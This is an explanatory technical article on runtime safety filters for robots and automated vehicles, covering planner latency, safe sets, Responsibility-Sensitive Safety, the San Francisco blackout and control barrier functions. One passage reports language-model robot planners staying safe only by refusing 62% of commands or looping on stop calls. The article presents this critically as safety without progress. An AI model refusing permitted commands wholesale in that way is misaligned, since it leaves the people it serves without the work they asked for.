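# Runtime safety filters and shielding for slow planners commanding fast controllers

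## Slow planners, fast controllers and safety filters

A runtime safety filter is a program that checks the commands of a robot or automated vehicle while the machine is running, and changes or blocks any that could lead to an accident. Many machines that need such a filter have two layers of control. The upper layer, the planner, chooses a route, a trajectory or a next action, which takes between a fraction of a second and a minute. The lower layer, the controller, turns the current plan into motor, steering or brake commands tens to thousands of times a second. The machine's surroundings keep changing while the planner works on its next plan, but the controller has only the old plan to follow until the new one is ready.

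*HANDOFF* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a machine, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints and software that runs at five rates. At the top, a reasoner splits an instruction into single tasks at 0.001 hertz, or about once every 17 minutes. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input, locates the objects for each task once every ten seconds. A skill selector sets targets for the hands and body height between 1 and 50 times a second. Below it, a learned body controller computes joint movements at 50 hertz, and the motors track them at 500 hertz, completing 5,000 cycles for each output of the vision-language model.

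The upper layers send the body controller only ten numbers: three speeds (forward, sideways, turning), a body height, and a position in space for each wrist. The controller handles gait and balance, so the robot will not fall over if the vision-language model takes a minute instead of ten seconds. But the controller's only inputs are those ten numbers and the robot's readings of its own motion, so it cannot detect that somebody has stepped into the path.

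### Why the layers are separate

Planners run more slowly than controllers partly because their models are larger. *Helix*, a 2025 control system from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, has a 7-billion-parameter model that runs at 7 to 9 hertz and an 80-million-parameter policy that runs at 200 hertz. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from 2026, describes a third network beneath these two, with 10 million parameters, that handles balance and contact at 1,000 hertz.

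Search also takes time, even when the model is small. The planner in *SWAP* (2026), which steers a humanoid's whole body around obstacles, is a diffusion model that refines random noise into a trajectory over many passes. These passes make it hard to produce joint commands at the required 30 to 50 hertz, so the planner issues waypoints at a lower rate and a faster controller follows them.

Layers also differ in their horizon, the stretch of future each has to consider. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) uses aircraft control as an example. Because the upper layer, guidance, has to find a trajectory all the way to the goal, it can run only at a slow rate. The lower layer has to keep an unstable aircraft on that trajectory, which requires a high rate and leaves time only for simple feedback laws.

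The split between planner and controller is optional. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) acknowledges that a single network could map camera images directly to joint commands, and that some networks of this kind already produce impressive behaviour. But it argues that an explicit command between the layers makes a robot easier to direct, debug and improve. The split also helps with safety, because a third program can inspect the command as it passes between the two layers.

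### Latency and timing bounds

Latency is the time from an observation until the command based on it takes effect. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) includes the time for sensing, estimating the robot's state, computing the command, communication and motor response. The period is the time between the start of one computation and the next. The hold time is how long a command stays in force before the machine checks or replaces it. Staleness is the age of the observations behind the plan the machine is executing.

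A model's latency, its period and the period of the commands sent to the vehicle are easy to confuse. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examines LMDrive, an open-source agent that follows natural-language instructions to drive a simulated car. The car must receive a command every 50 milliseconds, but one call to the model takes 89 milliseconds. The agent therefore calls the model at every other time step and repeats the previous command in between. It sends commands every 50 milliseconds, but the model's period and the hold time of each decision are both 100 milliseconds.

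As *FASTER* (2026) points out for robot policies in general, the worst-case reaction time is the period plus the latency, because an event may occur just after a computation has begun, and the policy can't respond to it until the next computation finishes. For LMDrive on a real road, that would be 189 milliseconds, before any delay in the cameras or the brakes. This delay does not show up in the simulator, because the simulator's clock stops while the model computes.

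A timing bound is a guaranteed upper limit on latency. Averages and percentiles are different things, as a small example makes clear. *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing* (2026) uses the following artificial latencies to test planners in simulated tasks such as intercepting an object:

| Statistic | Latency (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Mean | 145 |
| Median | 130 |
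| 95th percentile | 262 |
| 99th percentile | 364 |
| Maximum | 500 |

A planner that runs twice a second makes 7,200 calls an hour, and about 72 of them exceed the 99th-percentile latency of 364 milliseconds. The experimenters computed each latency as 40 + 90e^(0.55n) milliseconds, where n is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The latencies have a maximum only because the experimenters cut the formula off at 500 milliseconds. Without the cut-off, about 11 calls an hour would take longer than 500 milliseconds, and one call every 16 or 17 hours would take longer than a second. Whatever latency limit a safety proof assumed, some call would eventually exceed it.

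Measured systems show the same pattern. *EgoOddball* (2026) ran a failure detector on robot recordings for four hours at five frames a second. At the 2,760 frames where the detector issued a score, the 99th-percentile latency for its visual output was 8.5 milliseconds. But across all 72,001 frames, 11 missed their 200-millisecond deadline, and the slowest took 464 milliseconds. Even the 99.9th percentile over the whole run would have been below the deadline, because more than 99.98% of frames were on time. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks in cars, requires the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks because stricter percentiles need longer test runs. That percentile leaves out the slowest 0.1% of calls, which is an average of one every 50 seconds for a network that runs 20 times a second.

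Language-model planners are slower, and their latency varies more. *HiMe* (2026) reports a median latency of 38.6 seconds and a 99th percentile of 57.3 for a robot planner that calls GPT-4o over the network, against 6.1 and 11.3 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model on a local machine. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) saw latency in one session climb from 17.6 seconds in the early turns to 85 in the late ones, because every call resent the whole conversation and the provider did not cache it. A short test at the start would have missed this increase. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a faster model would lower all of these figures but still not guarantee an upper bound. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of communication delays between vehicles and roadside equipment, is unusually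 careful to call each of its extremes "a maximum observed value" rather than a worst case, because it had established no bound on computing or network time.

### Safe sets, and the drone that can no longer stop

How much a late answer matters depends on the machine's state when it needs the answer. Hsu, Hu and Fisac's (2023) review, *The Safety Filter*, begins with the failure set, which contains the states that the machine must never reach, such as a collision. A machine outside the failure set can still be unsafe. In their example, a drone has not yet crashed but is flying towards an obstacle too fast for any command to prevent the crash.

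Suppose the drone flies straight at a wall at speed v = 10 m/s and can only brake, with a maximum deceleration of a = 5 m/s². Its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 10 metres. If it is still flying at 10 m/s when it is 8 metres from the wall, it can't avoid a collision.

The designer wants a set of states that the machine never has to leave. Here x is the state, u is the command, and f(x, u) is the state one control cycle later. A set Ω is controlled-invariant if there is a control policy π such that f(x, π(x)) is in Ω for every x in Ω. Checking one step is enough for all time, because the next state is also in Ω and so meets the same condition. The robust version adds a disturbance, which represents wind, wear and model errors, and requires the condition to hold for every disturbance within stated limits. A safe set is a controlled-invariant set that does not overlap the failure set.

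For the drone, the states in which the distance to the wall exceeds the stopping distance v²/(2a) form a safe set, with full braking as the policy. Each metre travelled under full braking reduces both distances by a metre, so the margin between them stays constant until the drone stops. At 12 metres from the wall the margin is 2 metres, which the drone covers in 0.2 seconds if it doesn't brake. If the planner has to order the braking, with the latencies in the table above, its mean of 145 milliseconds is fast enough, but about one call in seven would come too late.

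### Monitor, intervention and fallback

The obvious remedy is to have a faster component do the braking. Hsu and colleagues compare safety filters from several research traditions and find that all of them have a fallback, a monitor and an intervention. The fallback is a controller or manoeuvre that can take over at any time and bring the machine to a resting state, usually standstill, that the designer assumes will stay safe. The monitor tests whether the fallback could still keep the machine out of the failure set after it carried out the proposed command for one cycle. The intervention is the rule for responding to the result, which may be to let the command through, switch to the fallback, or substitute the nearest command that passes the test.

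In every control cycle, the drone's monitor computes where the proposed command would take the drone and where full braking from that point would bring it to rest. If the drone would stop short of the wall, the command goes through. Otherwise the filter brakes, which is sure to work because the previous cycle's check established that the drone can stop from its present state. Repeating this reasoning every cycle gives the general theorem of Hsu and colleagues that if the fallback passes the monitor's test at the start and disturbances remain within their limits, the machine never enters the failure set, regardless of the commands proposed. The filter only has to keep the fallback available and may never need to run it.

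Some monitors carry out the test by simulating the machine forward, as in the drone example. Others evaluate a function worked out beforehand, and the best-known functions of this kind are control barrier functions. For discrete decisions, such as which of four directions to take, engineers usually call the filter a shield. Many robots have only weaker safeguards. The G1 of Yang and colleagues, for example, clips its commands, keeps wrist targets within a fixed workspace, filters them for balance and has an operator with an emergency stop. Clipping and workspace limits constrain each command separately, without checking whether the robot could still stop after carrying it out.

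Hsu and colleagues also describe a perfect filter. It uses the largest possible safe set and overrides only commands that could take the machine out of that set in the next cycle. With such a filter, one can design the task policy (their name for whatever proposes the commands) as if there were no dangers and still reach the best performance that any safe policy could achieve. This is because the filter leaves every safe course of action unchanged and lets through only safe commands. A manufacturer could then replace the planner every month without redoing the safety argument.

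Hardly anyone can compute this filter. The standard numerical method represents the states on a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables, while the G1's joint angles and speeds alone make 58. Working filters therefore rely on smaller safe sets and block some harmless commands. The safety theorem still applies, because it holds for any fallback that passes the test. But the performance guarantee is lost, because a planner designed without accounting for an over-cautious filter may have its commands blocked repeatedly. Some designers therefore give the planner a model of the filter, which gives up part of the separation between the two.

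### Safety without progress

A machine that never moves can satisfy every theorem so far. Those theorems concern safety, which means the machine never reaches the failure set, and not liveness, which means it eventually makes progress. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot at rest among fixed obstacles is in a safe set, though some customers may be dissatisfied with it, and that early self-driving prototypes would take the motorway exit when they failed to merge.

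Language-model planners can follow safety rules and still fail to carry out commands. Bajrami and colleagues gave several models five written safety rules for a G1 robot and sent them a hundred commands per session. In simulation, qwen3:30b broke no rules, but only by refusing 62% of the commands. In an early run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the camera off and a person nearby, the model called the stop function hundreds of times without ever completing its reply, and the robot no longer responded to anyone. A safety filter would not have intervened, because the rules required the robot to stop. Bajrami and colleagues limited the model to 20 function calls per command, and they recommend a watchdog outside the model to break such loops. They also conclude that monitors on board the robot should handle time-critical rules, while the language model should only make decisions at the pace of a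 conversation.

Planner delays affect safety and reaching the destination differently. The theorem of Hsu and colleagues assumes that the machine can set a new command instantly in every control cycle, so the measurement, the monitor's test and the intervention all have to fit into that cycle. It assumes nothing about the planner's speed, and the filter treats a silent planner as one that keeps proposing its old command. Reaching the destination, however, requires the planner to answer eventually. Other guarantees are harder to classify, such as that a route which was clear of pedestrians ten seconds ago is still clear. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, considers a robot whose language model may answer after most of a minute or never, and has the robot's own clock start the braking, so that the safety argument needs no limit on the model's response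 time. Designers and assessors of any such machine need to determine which guarantees require the planner to answer on time and which require only the fast layer to do so.

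## Deciding where the machine may stop and how fast it must react

Before choosing a filter, a designer has to specify the failure set, the resting state where the fallback ends, and the longest reaction time the machine can tolerate. The reaction time follows from the other two once speeds and braking limits are fixed. The best-known worked example is the distance one car must keep behind another.

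### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted an alternative to proving safety by counting miles driven. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that an automated car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again. RSS instead checks the car's situation from moment to moment, whichever planner chose the manoeuvre.

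In the simplest case, two cars drive in a single lane and neither reverses. The failure set contains every state in which the rear car has hit the front one, and in the resting state the rear car stands still behind it. In the worst case the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car is still accelerating and takes some time to react. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b_r. The front car brakes by at most b_f. The smallest safe gap is

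d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative.

The first term is the distance the rear car covers during the response time at its present speed, and the second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates throughout. By the end of that time it is travelling at v_r + aρ, so the third term is its stopping distance from that speed, calculated with the same formula as for the drone in front of the wall. The last term, the front car's stopping distance, is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while it brakes.

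The formula compares only the start of the manoeuvre with its end. This is enough if b_r is smaller than b_f, as the proof assumes. The front car then always slows faster than the rear car, so once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster until the front car has stopped, and the gap keeps shrinking. A designer whose car has excellent brakes might enter a b_r larger than b_f, and the formula can then give too small a gap. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with b_r = 8 m/s², b_f = 4 m/s² and a response time of one second during which the rear car does not accelerate. The formula gives a safe gap of 0.9 metres, but the gap would shrink by 2 metres before the rear car began to brake.

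For a more ordinary case, suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at at least 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most.

| Response time (s) | Travelled before braking (m) | Own braking distance (m) | Front car's braking distance (m) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 28.9 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 32.0 | 14.1 | 26 |
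| 1 | 16.0 | 36.1 | 14.1 | 38 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 78.1 | 14.1 | 164 |

With these values the formula simplifies to d = 14.1 + 22.5ρ + 1.5ρ². Even a car that reacted instantly would need 14 metres, because its brakes are weaker than those of the car in front, and each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds a little over 2 metres. The designer can also start from a known gap and solve for ρ. A car that follows two seconds behind another at this speed has a gap of 30 metres, so its longest tolerable reaction time is 0.68 seconds.

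### Whose response time it is

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure the response time ρ from the moment the gap becomes smaller than d. During those ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything that keeps its acceleration within a. It must then brake at a rate of at least b_r until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car must not set off until the gap is safe. They prove by induction that this prevents collisions. The car first sets off with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the definition of d guarantees that the required response ends without a collision, with either a safe gap or a stopped car. A stopped car sets off again only with a safe gap, so the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

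So ρ has to be the worst-case reaction time of whichever layer orders the braking, and if that layer is a planner that may never answer, no gap is long enough. A planner that needs five seconds requires a gap of 164 metres, which is 11 seconds of driving at 15 m/s, and other drivers would keep moving into it. The gap is this large partly because the formula assumes the car may speed up from 15 to 25 m/s while it waits. If the fast layer prevents any acceleration during the wait, 89 metres are enough. Even without acceleration, the GPT-4o planner in *HiMe* would need 593 metres at its median latency, and more for the slower half of its calls.

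The response time ρ in the formula must therefore be that of the fast layer. If the controller or its safety filter measures the gap and can brake without waiting for the planner, ρ is a few tenths of a second at most, and the planner's latency no longer enters the calculation. The rules already allow for bad commands from the planner during the response time, as long as acceleration stays within a, so the fast layer must enforce that limit too. It also needs its own measurements of the gap and both speeds, because using a gap the planner measured five seconds ago would add the planner's delay back into the calculation.

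The check needs little enough computation to run in this layer. A car surrounded by traffic can work out the acceleration limit for each neighbouring car separately and obey the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never contradict each other. For instance, the definitions do not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because the car might have to brake for one in front at the same moment.

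### Objections to RSS

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the parameters. The rear car can't determine how hard the front car is able to brake, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_f. Raising b_f from 8 to 10 m/s² in the example with a one-second response increases the gap from 38 to 41 metres. Treating the front car as already stationary, which is the limit as b_f goes to infinity, increases it to 52 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads, so that all drivers can rely on the same assumptions. This would help settle blame for a crash, but the car would still have to detect the road's condition. If ice reduces the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² and the front car has better tyres, the safe gap is 74 metres. A rear car that keeps only 38 metres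 is then in danger, and its filter doesn't detect it.

A car that obeys RSS can still be in a crash. If it is boxed in on a motorway, for example, it cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a rule against ever being in such a position would mean "staying in the parking lot". They model RSS on the legal duty of care, under which drivers must take reasonable precautions and may assume that others behave within reasonable limits. RSS is meant to ensure that the car does not cause an accident. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states this as a guarantee for any driving policy, but the guarantee depends on the parameters and on correct measurements. RSS's inventors deal with sensing errors separately, by requiring at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. Other researchers have tried to build sensing uncertainty into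 the rules. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites one such extension, PURSS.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that RSS has equations for the cars' motion but no formal logic for the obligations, so nobody can derive what the rules imply. It supplies a logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers part of the objection with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete choices. It proves that cars following the rules do not collide, though only for motion along the lane, and translates the model into executable code in a way that preserves the proof. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrected a small error that Thusitha Parakrama of Mobis Parts Europe had found in the original derivation.

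These objections don't affect the point about response time, but they show that a following-distance proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions about other cars are correct. The claim that the resting state is safe also depends on such assumptions.

### When standing still is safe

Most safety filters, including RSS, treat a stationary vehicle as out of danger. This assumption is reasonable in a closed warehouse if every other vehicle also stops for obstacles, the robot's brakes hold without power, and the robot is not blocking a fire exit.

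A stationary car on a motorway is an obstacle. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s, takes one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 142 metres to stop, and may not see that far around a bend or past a lorry. The stopped car is then safe only if every approaching driver is attentive. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a car that has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road to move onto it at 2 miles an hour, according to a company letter of February 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). At the time of the letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

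An aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Until it lands it can only circle, which is safe for as long as the fuel lasts, and a hovering drone is limited in the same way by its battery. An aircraft that loses contact with its pilot therefore has to do something other than stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps following the pilot's last known commands and changes them only as far as necessary to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Cars can also run out of energy, and then they stop in a place that nobody chose. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.

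### The freezing-robot problem

A robot in a crowd can usually stop without hurting anyone, although a person may still walk into it. But if it moves only when its path is safe against everything the people around it could do, it may never start again. Robotics researchers call this the freezing-robot or frozen-robot problem, and Zheng and colleagues trace it to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause.

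Suppose that people walk at up to 1.5 m/s and may turn in any direction. One second from now, each person could be anywhere within a circle 1.5 metres in radius. Four people spread evenly over a hall 20 metres square could together reach 7% of the floor in that time. After four seconds, the circles have a radius of 6 metres and cover about 95% of the floor. A planner that looks four seconds ahead and must avoid every circle will find almost no path, even though people cross such halls all the time. Slow planning makes this worse, because the circles start growing when the robot makes its observations. If the observations are three seconds old when the robot begins to move, each circle already has a radius of 4.5 metres.

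The remedies relax the worst-case assumption. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the robot's movements and the crowd's jointly, since people make room for each other. Zheng and colleagues review planners that prepare several plans with the same first stretch, such as one for a pedestrian who crosses and one for a pedestrian who waits. The robot can drive that stretch before it is clear what the pedestrian will do. The inventors of RSS similarly reject a rule that a car must never make another driver adjust, because a car that obeyed it would block traffic.

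Each of these remedies gives up some protection, because the guarantee no longer covers people who act outside the predictions. A designer can limit the loss by using the optimistic predictions only when the planner chooses a route, and leaving the emergency stop to a fast layer that assumes less about people's behaviour.

### The minimal risk condition

Engineers of automated vehicles call the resting state a minimal risk condition. Zheng and colleagues give the example of stopping safely on the hard shoulder, and also define the term mathematically. The vehicle is in one of several modes, such as normal operation or a sensor failure. Each mode has a set of admissible states and a smaller set of minimal-risk states within it. A valid fallback must keep the vehicle in admissible states until it reaches a minimal-risk state after a finite number of steps K, then keep it in minimal-risk states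 from then on. Some planners compute such a stop with every plan.

The definition leaves the designer to choose K and to decide which states count as minimal risk. K must be finite but can be as large as one likes, so the definition alone doesn't limit how long the vehicle may take to reach safety. Zheng and colleagues observe that published designs rarely connect their mathematical sets to what regulators mean by "minimal risk". Most designs also assume that the vehicle detects its own fault immediately and that its brakes and steering respond as intended.

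Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has argued for years that the term "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* discusses an evening when many cars paused in live traffic lanes to wait for remote help, where human drivers would not have paused. Smith writes that a car that does this arguably belongs in level 3.

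### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars have no remote drivers, but they can ask a staff member, called a remote assistance agent, for advice on an ambiguous situation. The agent then acts as a slow supervisor of the car's software.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, describes what went wrong. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the outage. Because so many lights failed at once, the requests spiked and formed a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

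*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. By Waymo's count, 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. Some reports misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked part of the fire service's response to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on Waymo's hotline for first responders, including one call of 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but complaints peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. because cars that were already stuck remained on the streets.

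Some of the 1,593 stops may have been ordinary gridlock. Waymo noted in its filing to the state regulator that, without an expert review of each stop, no one can be certain the car needed the agent's help to continue. SFMTA likewise acknowledged that its records could not cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no software failure in Waymo's cars during the San Francisco outage. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco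 Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo could cope with an earthquake.

Koopman is right that the cars did roughly what their designers intended, but the designers also chose the resting state. A car that stands at a junction for a few seconds is a minor nuisance, but one that stands there for twenty minutes is an obstruction, and a worse one when other robotaxis are stuck behind it. Smith noticed in the pictures that some Waymos were blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. A safety argument based on one car at a time would not cover this problem.

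### Remote assistance and its missing time limit

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two months after the blackout, reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The median one-way message time between car and agent is 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. These times exclude assigning the request to an agent and the agent studying it. The company's letter to Senator Markey puts the average wait, including those steps, at "a matter of seconds". The senator also asked for the worst case, but Waymo's answer did not give one.

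An average wait is a poor guide to what happens during a burst of requests. Suppose 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. As long as fewer arrive, the typical wait is short. If 300 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 90 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request has 900 others ahead of it and waits more than four minutes. The wait keeps growing until requests slow down, and a faster network connection would not help. Smith suspected that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests across the industry could make such delays even longer.

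The cars' collision avoidance did not depend on the agents. According to Waymo's letter, the car keeps control of the driving while it waits for advice, may reject that advice, and usually resolves its question before an answer arrives. RSS requires this division of labour, with the fast layer responsible for braking. The letter also says that the car pulls over by itself after a collision or when it cannot maintain a stable connection. Neither condition covers a car that has a working connection to an agent who is busy with other cars. A limit on the wait itself, after which the car leaves the traffic lane, would cover both a lost connection and a full queue, as long as the car can find somewhere to go without advice.

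Other companies revealed little more. Senator Markey's staff questioned seven American operators for the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and none would disclose how often its cars receive human help. May Mobility gave a worst-case one-way latency of 500 milliseconds and Zoox gave 333 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. Zoox said its cars would not act on advice based on outdated images if the advice conflicted with reality. The report casts doubt on such assurances, citing federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. The car's own check failed to catch advice that broke a traffic rule, and a fast layer that checks only for collisions would also miss it.

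Waymo's first change after the blackout was to send its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That reduces the number of requests in this particular emergency. At a hearing in March 2026, summarised by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, the company said it had also trained more hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would be able to respond faster. Police officers had directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and such junctions remained a problem for its cars. In November 2026, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the company recalled its software over manually controlled junctions and closed motorway lanes, after California had banned its cars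 from the state's motorways.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that from 1 July 2026 California law requires operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. That limit does not cover a car at a dark junction, which waits until an agent is free unless its designers have given it a time limit.

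## Filtering every command of the fast controller

Once the designer has settled the failure set, the resting state and the longest tolerable reaction time, the fast layer still needs a rule for filtering each command before sending it. The rule was simple for the drone flying at a wall, because its safety margin in every state was its distance to the wall minus its stopping distance. Most machines have no such formula, so the designer has to compute the margin numerically or construct a function that serves the same purpose.

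### The Hamilton–Jacobi value function

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the general method for computing the margin. It starts from ℓ(x), the signed distance from the state x to the failure set, which is negative inside the set. The value function V(x) is the smallest ℓ that the machine will ever reach from x under the best possible commands and the worst possible disturbances. For the drone approaching at 10 m/s, V is 2 metres when the wall is 12 metres away and −2 metres when it is 8 metres away. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set.

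Hsu and colleagues give the computation in discrete time. Let f(x, u, w) be the state one control cycle after x, under command u and disturbance w. The computation sets V equal to ℓ at the end of some horizon and works backwards one cycle at a time:

V_k(x) = min { ℓ(x), max_u min_w V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }.

The outer minimum keeps the smallest distance along the way. Inside it, the command maximizes the future value and the disturbance minimizes it, as in a two-player game. After enough steps V usually stops changing, and the result then holds for all time.

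The filter built on V passes the proposed command through if V would stay non-negative afterwards, whatever the disturbance. Otherwise it sends the command that maximises V. This is the perfect filter of Hsu and colleagues. The motion can be rough, because the filter alternates between the planner's command and full evasion if the planner keeps steering towards a wall.

The grid computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes direct use of V intractable in most cases, according to the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017). With 51 grid points per variable, a grid has about 133,000 cells for three variables and 6.8 million for four. For six variables, roughly the practical limit, it has 17.6 billion cells, which take up 70 gigabytes at four bytes each. Even with only two grid points per variable, a grid for the 58 joint angles and speeds of the G1 robot would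 have 2.9 × 10¹⁷ cells.

Below that limit, computing V has become much faster. Engineers used to spend minutes or hours computing V before a mission and store it as a table, which was wrong as soon as the wind or the road friction changed. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver that takes 9 milliseconds for a standard three-variable pursuit problem on one workstation graphics card. A four-variable problem with 31 grid points per variable takes 16 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot to recompute V in every cycle of a 30-hertz controller. With 51 points per variable, the time rises to 0.22 seconds, or nearly seven cycles. Computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants". They have not yet tested the recomputed V as a filter on a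 robot whose disturbances change during the mission.

Neural networks can approximate V for much larger systems. Feng, Sahin and Thorup (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained such approximations on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. Their filter also worked on unfamiliar race tracks and on a physical radio-controlled car. But a network can be wrong in states its training did not cover, and Hsu and colleagues stress that such filters come with no guarantees.

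### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives up the largest safe set in return for a much cheaper test. It is a function h(x) that is non-negative on a chosen safe set and negative outside it. Writing ḣ for the rate at which h changes under command u, the filter requires every command to satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a continuous, increasing function with α(0) = 0. For h to qualify as a barrier function, the machine must have at least one such command available in every safe state. The most common choice, according to *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), is α(h) = γh with a constant γ. At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the condition forbids any further decrease, while far inside the set h may fall quickly. With the linear choice, h can fall no faster than exponential decay, so it may approach zero but never becomes negative.

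Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and can set its speed directly. Let h be its clearance in metres and u its closing speed. Then ḣ = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ γh. With γ = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 1 metre away and up to 1 m/s when it is half a metre away. Suppose the planner commands 1.5 m/s and then sends no further commands. The filter passes this command unchanged until the clearance falls to 0.75 metres, then lowers the speed in proportion to the clearance. The robot keeps slowing as it nears the wall and never touches it.

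The drone needs a different h because it cannot change its speed at once. If s is its distance to the wall, v its speed and a its maximum deceleration, h = s − v²/(2a) works. If u is now the acceleration towards the wall, ḣ = −v(1 + u/a), and the condition becomes u ≤ a(γh/v − 1). At 12 metres and 10 m/s, h is 2 metres, and with γ = 2 per second the drone has to brake at 3 m/s² or more. The barrier filter therefore brakes earlier and more gently than the Hamilton–Jacobi switch, which would still do nothing at this point and would apply the full 5 m/s² when the margin ran out.

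When a command fails the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that passes:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where u_p is the proposed command. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear conditions. The condition is linear because the equations of motion of many machines have the form ẋ = F(x) + G(x)u. Once the controller has measured x, the inequality reduces to c·u ≥ b, with c and b fixed by the current state. The permitted commands fill one side of a plane, and the filter moves u_p straight onto the plane.

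When the commands have no limits, the filter's output has a simple formula, which Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021) derive in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*. If u_p misses the condition by an amount r = b − c·u_p, the filter sends u_p + rc/‖c‖². For example, if a robot half a metre from the wall receives a command to move at 1.5 m/s towards it and 1 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

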